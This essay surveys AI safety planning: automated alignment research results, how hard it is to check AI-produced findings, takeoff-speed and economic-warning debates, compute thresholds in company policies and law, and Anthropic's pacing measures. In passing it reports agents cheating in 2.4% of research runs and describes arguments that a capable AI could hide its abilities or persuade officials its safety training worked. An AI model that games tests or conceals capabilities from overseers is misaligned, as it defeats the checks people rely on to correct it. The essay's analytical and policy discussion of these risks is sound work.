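In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults in models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it without making the model less capable. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The best methods worked on all ten faults. They also worked on a test the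 agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers worked on seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of them. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

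The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had to submit an idea without trying it, while the agents could test a method, see the score and improve it. The agents' figure is also the best of around 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The result is still strong evidence that AI can search for fixes quickly and cheaply, but it doesn't measure any speed-up over a human team that is free to experiment.

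Researchers disagree about how much human direction the agents need. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from a human idea, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people are still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. The tasks explain much of the difference. Chen's agents had to improve their scores on tests people had chosen, while the task in the other study was to create the tests.

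Choosing what to measure may be the slower part of alignment research. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) suggests giving AI the "number-go-up tasks", whose results anyone can measure, so that people can spend their time deciding which numbers matter. Some questions are hard to turn into numbers, such as whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models. Wen and colleagues also expect the bottleneck to move from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing good tests.

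AI is weaker at this kind of judgement so far. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals in 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed strong preferences. The best model agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% by chance. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals, so people find such judgements hard too.

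### Whether people can check the results

Producing twenty times as many findings means twenty times as much progress only if the findings are true. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that AI could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a model is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. They think alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically flawed, and these are the hardest to supervise.

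One such task is deciding what a test result means for a system in real use. Researchers can't safely put a suspect AI in charge of a power grid to see whether it misbehaves, so they study weaker models or artificial scenarios and judge how far the results apply. If developers train an AI to make these judgements by rewarding the ones people approve of, it learns to make mistakes people don't notice.

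Combining evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten tests would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If their errors were independent, all ten would miss it one time in ten billion. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that defeats every test, the chance that they all miss it is at least one in twenty. Agents could run a million more tests that rest on the same assumption without bringing the chance below that. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with AI, because agents that share training data and parameters are likely to share mistakes.

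In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but in alignment an error might be discovered only after a company has released a dangerous system. The risk would also build up if each generation of AI did the research meant to show that the next was safe. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a serious unnoticed error, the chance of at least one in ten steps would be about 40%. Faster development would fit those ten steps into fewer years, leaving less time between them to find errors.

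Some safeguards already work for crisp tasks. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, so that it couldn't invent an explanation afterwards. An AI monitor read the code, and the team kept one test hidden. They found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. These methods can catch an agent that breaks the rules of a test, but they can't detect when the test itself measures the wrong thing.

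Checking research may take less time than doing it. Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect that to change if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then find methods that people can't follow. Suppose the two slow years in the ten-year programme were all spent on checking. If checking took three times as long because AI produced so much work, or such unfamiliar work, the programme would take 6.4 years instead of 2.4, and more than half of the time saved by faster research would be lost.

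### What factories can show about output and time

Safety research has never sped up greatly, so there is no direct evidence on whether it improves with the amount of work done or with time. Economists have asked the same question about manufacturing. In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a roughly fixed percentage each time total production doubled. This pattern, called an experience curve, supports counting in doublings, whereas the rival view that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year supports counting in years.

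Béla Nagy and three co-authors tested both on records for 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Wright's formula gave slightly better forecasts, but the yearly one was close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production of most technologies grows at a fairly steady exponential rate. If x is total production to date and w measures how fast costs fall with experience, Wright's formula is

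cost = B × x^(−w)

When production grows steadily at rate g, x is proportional to e^(gt), and the formula becomes

cost = B′ × e^(−wgt)

When production grows at a steady rate, Wright's view that costs fall with cumulative production and the view that they fall with time both predict a fixed percentage fall each year. For example, if costs fall 20% with each doubling of production and production doubles every two years, costs fall 20% every two years, and nobody can tell from the figures whether production or time is responsible. The predictions differ only if the growth rate changes. If production started to double every month, costs would fall 20% a month on Wright's view, but still 20% every two years if they depended on time.

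The Second World War provided such a change. American factories made far more aircraft, ships and weapons because the armed forces ordered them, not because they had become cheaper. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer use records of this production to attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and about half to a trend over time that did not depend on how much the factories produced.

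If experience and the trend each account for half the normal fall in a factory's costs, producing 20 times as fast makes costs fall 10.5 times as fast (on a logarithmic scale). The savings add up, so the factory can benefit from experience without waiting for the trend. But if a research programme needs both halves of its work and only one half runs 20 times as fast, the whole programme runs only 1.9 times as fast under Amdahl's law. An even split in factory costs therefore doesn't mean that safety research would behave like a programme with half its steps fixed.

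The wartime trend also need not reflect a fixed calendar pace. It may partly reflect better materials and methods from other industries, which could come sooner in a faster-growing economy. Factories also learn from faults that inspectors and users can see, whereas a safety team that doubles its experiments without noticing that they share a flaw may learn very little. So the wartime figures are good evidence against measuring all progress in a single unit, but planners can't use them to work out what share of safety research will stay slow.

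### Which work gains from an early start

In 2014, Toby Ord asked when people should work to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he gave one main reason to wait and four to start early.

The reason to wait is that people can't see far ahead. If they study a specific danger decades in advance, before they know what the technology looks like, they may study the wrong version of it. Hanson's case for waiting is similar, but Ord applies the argument mainly to research on particular risks.

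Work that sets a direction is more valuable when done early, because a small correction at the start avoids a large one later. Work that builds people's skills, such as training, or grows the field is also more valuable early. If each researcher could recruit and train one more every two years, one person would become two after two years and 32 after ten. Ord's last reason is serial depth. If a problem takes many steps in sequence, a large group that starts late may not finish, even if it puts in more total hours than a small group that started early. He concluded that people should concentrate on direction, skills and growth for the next decade and leave more of the research on specific risks until afterwards.

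That decade has now passed, and the systems that people worry about are much closer to ones they can study today, so the argument for waiting to see the technology has weakened. Recruiting more researchers helps only if they finish their training in time. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027, someone who starts a doctorate now will probably graduate too late to contribute before then.

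Setting a research direction matters even more when AI does the research. Whoever chooses a benchmark decides what agents will spend thousands of hours trying to improve, and a poor choice could misdirect all of that work. There is less reason to hurry with routine searches for better training methods, because next year's agents will probably do them better and more cheaply. Some of this searching is still worth doing now, to protect people who use today's models and to learn how agents cheat while the stakes are low.

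Steps that take a fixed amount of time should start first, but Ord's reason for waiting also applies most strongly to them. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a two-year trial that begins today will end when leading models use 25 times as much training compute as the model in the trial. Its findings about that model's behaviour may not apply to the newer ones. A two-year study of how well human reviewers catch errors planted in AI research would keep more of its value, because human reviewers will change less than the models.

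## Whether economic growth would give warning before the danger

Planners can safely postpone some work only if they will see the danger coming. Many people expect economic growth to speed up for several years before AI becomes powerful enough to do very large harm. If they are right, planners could wait for unusually high growth figures and still have time to act.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

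Paul Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* is the best-known statement of this expectation. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, it revisits some of Robin Hanson's arguments and adds new ones. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, about six times today's rate. He expects the same pattern at other speeds, so an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling.

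His main reason was that people can usually build a worse version of a machine before they build a very good one. He thought a somewhat worse version of extremely powerful AI would still have almost as large an effect. Companies would then have AI that could raise growth to perhaps 50% before they had AI that could double output in a year, and he expected the gap between the two to last years. He argued that most past technologies fit this pattern, and that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception. On this view, by the time extremely powerful AI arrived, weaker AI would already have transformed the world and most people would be alarmed.

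By this definition, at least four years pass between the start of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling. The warning time is shorter because people have to notice the change first. If growth jumped straight to 19% a year, people would see it in the first annual figure, three years before the one-year doubling could begin. But growth would probably rise gradually, and most of the increase could come late, which would leave less warning.

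*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains why. Divide the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part starts so small that it hardly affects total growth until shortly before it dominates. Suppose the AI part, A, becomes k times larger every year while the rest, R, grows by 3%. Total output doubles over the next year when

kA + 1.03R = 2(A + R), or A = 0.97R ÷ (k − 2)

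If the AI part of the economy triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the whole economy begins when AI accounts for about half of it. If the AI part quadruples every year, that doubling begins when AI's share is only about a third. The table uses yearly growth of 9% as the first clear sign.

| Path | Growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Total growth over the four years | Time left after the first clear sign |
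|---|---|---|---|
| **Growth jumps to 19%** | 19%, 19%, 19%, 19% | 2-fold | 3 years |
| **AI part triples every year** | 6%, 10%, 23%, 52% | 2.2-fold | 2 years |
| **AI part quadruples every year** | 4%, 5%, 12%, 36% | 1.7-fold | 1 year |

The takeoff stops being slow by Christiano's definition once the AI part of output grows more than about 3.2-fold a year, even though that growth is steady. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, and the training compute of leading models grows fivefold. Neither figure measures what AI adds to output, but they show that steady growth in AI could be above or below that threshold.

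### Has output ever doubled without such a warning?

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for past cases in which growth sped up too abruptly to meet Christiano's definition. It used Wikipedia's estimates of gross world product, which came mostly from Bradford DeLong. For each date, it calculated how long output had taken to double and whether output had completed an earlier doubling in at most four times as many years.

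They found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. They had so few figures for the second case that they had to extrapolate. Output had grown by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years and needed to grow by $1.8 billion to double. At that pace, doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

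The period from 1300 to 1600 was nearly a third exception. Output doubled in those three centuries but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. However, it had doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200, so the period narrowly fails to count as an exception. Some of the growth after 1300 was also recovery, since output had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

The second exception coincides roughly with the start of farming, and the industrial revolution isn't on the list. The record therefore suggests that a slower doubling would come first if AI changes the economy as industry did, but there might be no such warning if the change is like the one farming may have caused. The early figures are so rough and so far apart that a single revision could add or remove an exception. A fast takeoff may therefore have a precedent, but the search can't show how likely such a takeoff is.

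### Three years or a decade

Hanson estimates the length of the next transition from the lengths of earlier ones. By his account in IEEE Spectrum, the change from hunting to farming took a few millennia, and the change from farming to industry took a few centuries. Both took much less time than the old economy needed to double, which was about 250,000 years for hunting and 900 years for farming.

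In 2008 he calculated that if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, relative to the speed of growth, output would begin to double every year within three years of a noticeable break from normal fluctuations. Within two more years, it might grow a million-fold, or about twenty doublings. If the transition were as abrupt as the one to farming, the change would be even faster.

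The length of the transition depends heavily on the choice of precedent. If "a few" means three, the industrial revolution took a third of the old doubling time and the farming revolution took about 1% of it. With today's doubling time of 22 years, a new transition would take about seven years if it followed the industrial precedent, or about three months if it followed the farming one.

In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Hanson wrote that the next transition would last roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. Another transition, to an even faster mode, might follow within a year or two. He thought a decade was plenty of time for the usual testing of large computer systems to reveal that an AI was pursuing the wrong goals.

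Hanson's two estimates are compatible because they start at different points. The decade covers the whole transition, including the years when faster growth could still look like an ordinary boom, while the three years begin only when the break is visible. A planner who started at the beginning of the transition might have time to get a law like the EU's AI Act in place, but one who waited for a visible break would not.

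The three-year path also gives less warning than Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires. For example, growth could be 3% in the last normal year and then 5%, 13% and 34% before the first one-year doubling. Output would rise by only 64% over those four years, similar to the rise when the AI part of the economy quadruples every year. So Hanson, who doubts sudden local takeoffs, may still expect a transition too fast to meet Christiano's definition.

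### Why the danger might come first

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who also worked on AI Impacts' search for precedents, thinks planners shouldn't rely on growth at all. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argues that they should care about the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This loss of influence would probably be gradual and might start years before AI did anything dramatic.

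His central argument has three steps:

1. Faster growth would be an effect of advances in AI, since he doubts that anything else could speed up the world economy much within twenty years.
2. A point of no return caused by AI would also be an effect of such advances.
3. The two effects may need different abilities and follow them after different delays, so nobody should assume that they will arrive together.

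He compares using growth to predict AI with using global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn. He accepts that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth or years later, but he gives several ways it could come first.

One argument that the danger could come before faster growth is based on cost. New AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. AI can't speed up the whole economy until it does many people's jobs for less than people cost, but a single system that guides a political faction from behind the scenes could be worth running even at a million dollars a day.

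Another reason growth might not give warning is that it takes time. Companies need years to design products, test them and build factories, and they have to compete with established firms. Political and military change can be quicker. Kokotajlo's example is Hernán Cortés, who conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system with the wrong goals might even win without conquering anything, by persuading officials that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying so already.

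People could also cause the loss of control themselves. A company that dismissed AI risk might use its own AI to win the argument about safety. AI built for persuasion could leave the public too confused or divided to deal with the problem. Rival governments might keep their best AI secret, so that it added little to economic output while the danger grew. It may also be easier to cause a catastrophe than to speed up economic growth. Kokotajlo observes that dozens of governments and other groups could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could raise world growth to about 9% a year or more.

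Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. He thinks many other peoples had already passed the point of no return.

Christiano objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% between 1500 and 1700 and 0.76% between 1700 and 1820. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported his argument less than he had thought, but he argued that an observer before 1700 could have attributed the faster growth to recovery from earlier disasters.

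In Christiano's modern version of the example, US output would double in 15 years and then again in seven, and a cautious observer wouldn't agree that a new era had begun until the end of the second doubling. He said this wouldn't surprise him. The two men may therefore disagree less about growth than about how much could go wrong while the evidence was still ambiguous.

### Fast takeoffs with slow growth

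Kokotajlo also objects to using growth to define the speed of a takeoff. In his view, people want a slow takeoff because they expect it to make the last years before the point of no return safer. Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by five conditions in that period:

- Smaller failures happen before catastrophic ones, and people can learn from them.
- The most important AI systems differ from one another and aren't all copies of one model.
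- Far more people worry about AI risk.
- Progress is spread across many projects.
- New technology is already changing the world quickly and in strange ways.

A reader, Ofer, suggested adding that nobody should build AI with a transformative ability while most influential people think such AI is very unlikely within a year. Kokotajlo liked the idea, which would help planners in particular because people who don't expect a danger may ignore early signs of it.

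These conditions can hold without a gradual rise in economic growth. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, useful AI takes years to spread, but everyone can see research advancing and smaller failures happening. The point of no return passes before growth rises, and annual growth later jumps from 3% to 300%. This takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition but fast by Christiano's.

His other scenario reverses this. A government takes over the country's main computing centres and, with a leading company, builds human-level AI. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, too much for most jobs, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. The point of no return passes quickly. High costs and remaining restrictions then slow growth enough that output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, but the warning comes after the point of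 no return.

Discussion of the essay focused on whether economic uses of AI would come early enough to serve as a warning. One argument that they would is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause disaster, so some useful work should come first. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth requires AI to take over an unusually large share of tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then it may also be able to cause at least one kind of disaster. The weak-links arithmetic partly supports this. If AI takes over a third of the economy, output rises between 1.2-fold and 1.8-fold. Spread over ten years, even the larger gain would raise annual growth from 3% to only about 9%.

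Matthew Barnett, another commenter, added that major technologies usually appear well before the productivity growth they cause. He quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that a new technology can lower output at first because firms have to reorganise around it. AI could therefore reduce growth at first, and few planners would read that as a warning.

Christiano remained unconvinced. According to Kokotajlo's later review of the essay, Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could use them to speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions existed. This is a good answer to the argument from delay where AI works through software that customers already have. It is weaker for factories, hospitals and building sites, and it doesn't address AI that is powerful but too expensive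 for ordinary work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects no economic warning. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, he said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died, partly because regulation limits how much AI can affect output. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and approval took up the rest of the time, so better AI for designing vaccines would hardly affect output. Similarly, AI might be able to drive cars long before officials allowed it on the roads. He thinks only AI powerful enough to get around such obstacles would change the growth figures, and by then it would be too late.

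Yudkowsky also argues that a capable AI system might hide what it can do. If it could conceal only 95% of its actions, it would have a reason to wait until it could conceal them all. A small improvement in ability would then cause a large change in behaviour, and the public would have seen nothing in between. His certainty that everyone will die goes well beyond this evidence, but his doubts about public reactions deserve weight even from people who expect growth to accelerate. He points out that governments left drug regulators to work at their usual pace during the Covid pandemic, so a clear warning might not bring an urgent response.

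### What AI has added to output so far

By late 2026, AI could do some tasks that take skilled people days and was speeding up AI research, but the best available estimates put its effect on the US economy at well under 1% of output.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the US economy would look like without the data-centre boom. Furman found that construction and equipment had raised output by only about 0.3%. Adding the extra spending by people made richer by rising share prices brought the total to about 0.6%, which is less than a hundredth of an economic doubling. Over the same period, from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2026, the training compute of leading models doubled about five times.

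The effect is so small mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. Spending on data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of US output, but imports made up about one percentage point of that. Gross world product includes chips made in Taiwan, so a planner who watches the world economy would see more of the boom, but the extra spending equals only about 0.3% of world output.

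Furman's 0.6% measures extra spending and leaves out any gain from workers using AI. He believes such gains have begun, but calls the signs debatable and not large. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had earlier found underlying productivity gains close to zero after removing the effect of investment, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

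US productivity growth has improved since 2019, but not enough for a planner to see a break with history. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and a long-run average of 2.2% since 1947. It rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), but quarterly figures are volatile, and growth over the whole year was 2.4%.

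Revisions make an early signal even harder to see. Mutikani (2026) reported in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that the government first estimated productivity growth for the quarter at 3.6% and output growth at 3.4%, then raised the output figure to 4.3%. Revisions of that size could easily hide a modest gain from AI.

Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that economists who expect slow change think new technologies only keep growth at its usual rate. If they are right, growth would give poor warning of any danger that could arrive without much growth.

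The figures so far support Kokotajlo's claim that AI's abilities can get far ahead of economic output. They don't refute Christiano, whose prediction is about much more powerful AI than today's, but the sequence he predicts would take time. If the OECD's growth forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are right, output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2029 and 2030 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2030. If AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition requires several years between that milestone and the first one-year doubling of output. Anyone who expects the danger soon after 2027 should therefore not expect economic growth to give warning of it.

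### Earlier signs

Kokotajlo thinks the market value of leading AI companies is a significantly better sign than world output. Investors can react to expected profits years before the profits appear in output. Market values have already risen a great deal. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. But investors can expect large profits from a company that isn't close to building anything dangerous. Share prices can also fall because of higher interest rates or a recession while AI keeps improving.

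Investment has also risen early. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5% of US output, or $840 billion a year, which is already a larger share of the economy than companies spent in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Heavy investment shows how much companies are betting on a technology, but the bet can fail, as it did when the telecommunications boom ended in a crash.

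AI revenue is better evidence of usefulness, because customers are paying for work that AI does now. But it doesn't reflect AI that a company keeps for itself. Cotra describes a scenario in which the leading AI company releases products only slightly better than its competitors' and uses its best models internally. Its revenue might look ordinary while its research accelerates.

Interest rates could reveal what lenders expect about growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. Economists often write this as

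real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth

Here the real interest rate is the rate after inflation, impatience is how strongly people prefer to consume sooner, and θ measures how quickly extra income loses its value to them. If impatience is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 19% gives a real rate of 20%. Hanson likewise expects interest rates to be very high in an economy where machines do most of the work.

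Nothing like that has happened. In December 2026, Mutikani reported that the Federal Reserve was about to raise its overnight rate to between 4% and 4.25%, before adjusting for inflation. The overnight rate mostly reflects current inflation and employment. Long-term rates would be a better guide to expectations, but even those would reflect only what investors believe. If most investors dismissed the possibility of very fast growth, or of a disaster before it, rates would give no warning of either.

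The automation of AI research is closer to the danger than any of these. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Cotra wants companies to disclose what share of their software changes AI both writes and reviews. A high share would show that people were largely no longer involved in the process. She also wants to know how much authority companies give AI over larger decisions, and suggests they publish their best internal test scores every three months, even when they have no product to release.

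She would not sound the alarm on test scores alone, because models keep outgrowing the tests. The clearest sign would be companies making discoveries faster, which she calls "a very late but also very clear signal". She told 80,000 Hours that such an alarm might come six, 12 or 18 months before AI became vastly more capable than people. Governments and companies could use that time to switch AI from building better AI to protecting people from it. At the current pace, training compute would double once in six months and about three times in 18.

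Companies have reasons to hide this evidence. Competitors may copy a company that reports fast progress, investors may be put off by one that reports slow progress, and reports of AI lying to staff are embarrassing. A government agency could collect the figures confidentially, but Cotra doubts that a small staff could interpret them quickly or convince everyone else. She thinks an alarm would require a public debate in which sceptical experts could examine the data and change their minds.

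METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a partial test of her proposal. METR found a speed-up while US productivity was still growing at close to its long-run rate, so this sign appeared before the economic one, as Kokotajlo's argument would predict. But because so much of the evidence is redacted, a sceptic such as Arvind Narayanan cannot yet check whether the warning is real.

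## What each unit means for a safety plan

In the best-known early safety policies, AI companies used growth in compute to decide when to run new tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests of dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests after every doubling. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for a test after every sixfold rise.

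Anthropic chose to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute because it wanted a warning while a model still had only about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning would then face another test before it reached the dangerous level.

A finished model can also become more capable with little extra compute, because people find better ways to fine-tune it, prompt it or connect it to tools. Anthropic therefore also promised tests every three months, and Google DeepMind aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

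How often the compute rules require a test depends on how fast software improves, which nobody knows well. The table combines an assumed fivefold yearly growth in training compute with low, middle and high estimates of software progress.

| Policy | Test after a rise of | Software improves 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, 2023** | 2× | 3.1 months | 2.1 months | 1.5 months |
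| **Anthropic, 2023** | 4× | 6.1 months | 4.3 months | 2.9 months |
| **Google DeepMind, 2024** | 6× | 7.9 months | 5.5 months | 3.8 months |

Anthropic's three-month limit would come first on the two slower estimates. On the fastest, the compute rule would come first by a few days.

All three companies have since moved away from compute multiples. Anthropic kept the fourfold rule in the October 2024 version of its policy, its second, but the third version, from February 2026, relies on risk reports every three to six months. OpenAI's April 2025 version applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, and to smaller updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version calls for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and another if a later version has meaningful new abilities.

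Dates and releases are easier for an outsider to check than effective compute, which requires an estimate of how efficient a company's algorithms are. But a rule that starts with a release can miss a model that the company uses only for its own research, though OpenAI's version covers some agents used only inside the company. A calendar rule can miss large gains between reports. If effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, a model's effective compute could grow sevenfold between two reports six months apart.

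### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly used physical compute, which companies can count without judging how good their algorithms are. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

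California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. But SB 53 sets its deadlines in calendar time. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and every three months the largest must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

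Compute appealed to regulators because companies needed scarce chips and energy to build more capable models. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could see which companies were scaling up by tracking those resources, and could roughly predict how capable a new model would be from what went into it. That worked best while most progress came from larger pretraining runs. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text.)

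Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of e each year, the compute needed for a given ability after t years is

compute needed = original compute ÷ e^t

If training efficiency improves tenfold each year, a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 operations in January 2026 would need 10^25 in January 2027. By then it would be below the compute threshold in California's law, and soon afterwards it would be below the EU's. By January 2029 it would need 10^23, less than was used to train GPT-3. If efficiency improves threefold each year instead, the drop to 10^25 would take about two years.

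California's training-compute threshold already has this problem. GPT-5 performed similarly to Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute, and it would be right at the threshold, while Grok 4 is well above it.

Both laws allow for updates. The Commission can change the EU's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and can also designate smaller models that it considers just as risky. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year. But officials would have to decide what the threshold is for, because a single number can't keep covering the same ability and also cover only the largest models. A threshold for the same ability would have to fall tenfold each year, while one for the largest models would have to rise about fivefold, so after two years they would be 2,500-fold apart.

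### A six-week delay and its modelled effect

Anthropic set its latest slowdown in calendar time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that AI companies should slow down without stopping. Among its own first steps, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by then (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. Smaller-scale capabilities research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time, "but far from all".

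As the second step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project estimated the effects of these steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The shorter waiting period has a much larger effect if the company maintains it throughout the takeoff.

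| Measure | Length or size | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Later pretraining** | 6 weeks, once | 2–3 days |
| **Wait before using a new model for research** | 14 days for each model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| **Longer wait** | 60–90 days for each model | about 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones |
| **Cap on compute for capabilities research** | 15% of the company's compute from January 2027 | about a year to an intelligence explosion |

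The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). In the paper's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research. Cutting that to 15% would leave its capabilities researchers with less than a quarter of the compute they had, or about two doublings less.

The group's model explains much of the spread. It measures the distance to its coding milestone in effective compute (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks software research into three parts: coding, compute for experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. As AI improves at coding and research taste, software progress speeds up, which produces better AI for the next round of research.

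In most of the group's simulations, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards human-level AI. Delaying one pretraining run doesn't stop that software research. Researchers can spend the six weeks testing better methods with existing models, then use them in the delayed run. The run starts late but with better software, so the company loses far less than six weeks of progress.

The waiting period slows the research itself, because each time Anthropic finishes a better model, its researchers must keep using the old one for two weeks. The wait matters more as progress accelerates, because a two-week-old model falls further behind.

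Waiting periods delay superintelligence by less than their combined length. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that 14-day waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days, assuming six more generations of models and no progress during each wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found a delay of 37 days for the same 14-day waits. The delay is shorter because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

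Gould and Bostock's results fit Lifland's, but both come from the same model, so they aren't independent evidence for the model. The AI Futures Project calls some of its inputs "intuitive guesses", and the ranges around its medians are wide. The contrast between the measures is more reliable than any of the figures, because it follows from whether research continues during the delay.

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Weeks are a sensible unit for measuring a company's place in the race. They also make sense for security staff who must protect the next AI system before its training starts, since they gain the full six weeks. But a team that must finish its work before AI becomes dangerous gains two or three days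 if the model is right.

### One plan in three futures

A worked example shows how the parts of a plan can fail for different reasons. Suppose a planner has three tasks:

- Legislators need three years to pass a safety law and bring it into force, however fast AI improves.
- A research programme would take five years at today's pace. One year of that work can't be accelerated, and AI can speed up the rest.
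- Testers examine the leading models after every fourfold rise in effective compute. Each round takes three months.

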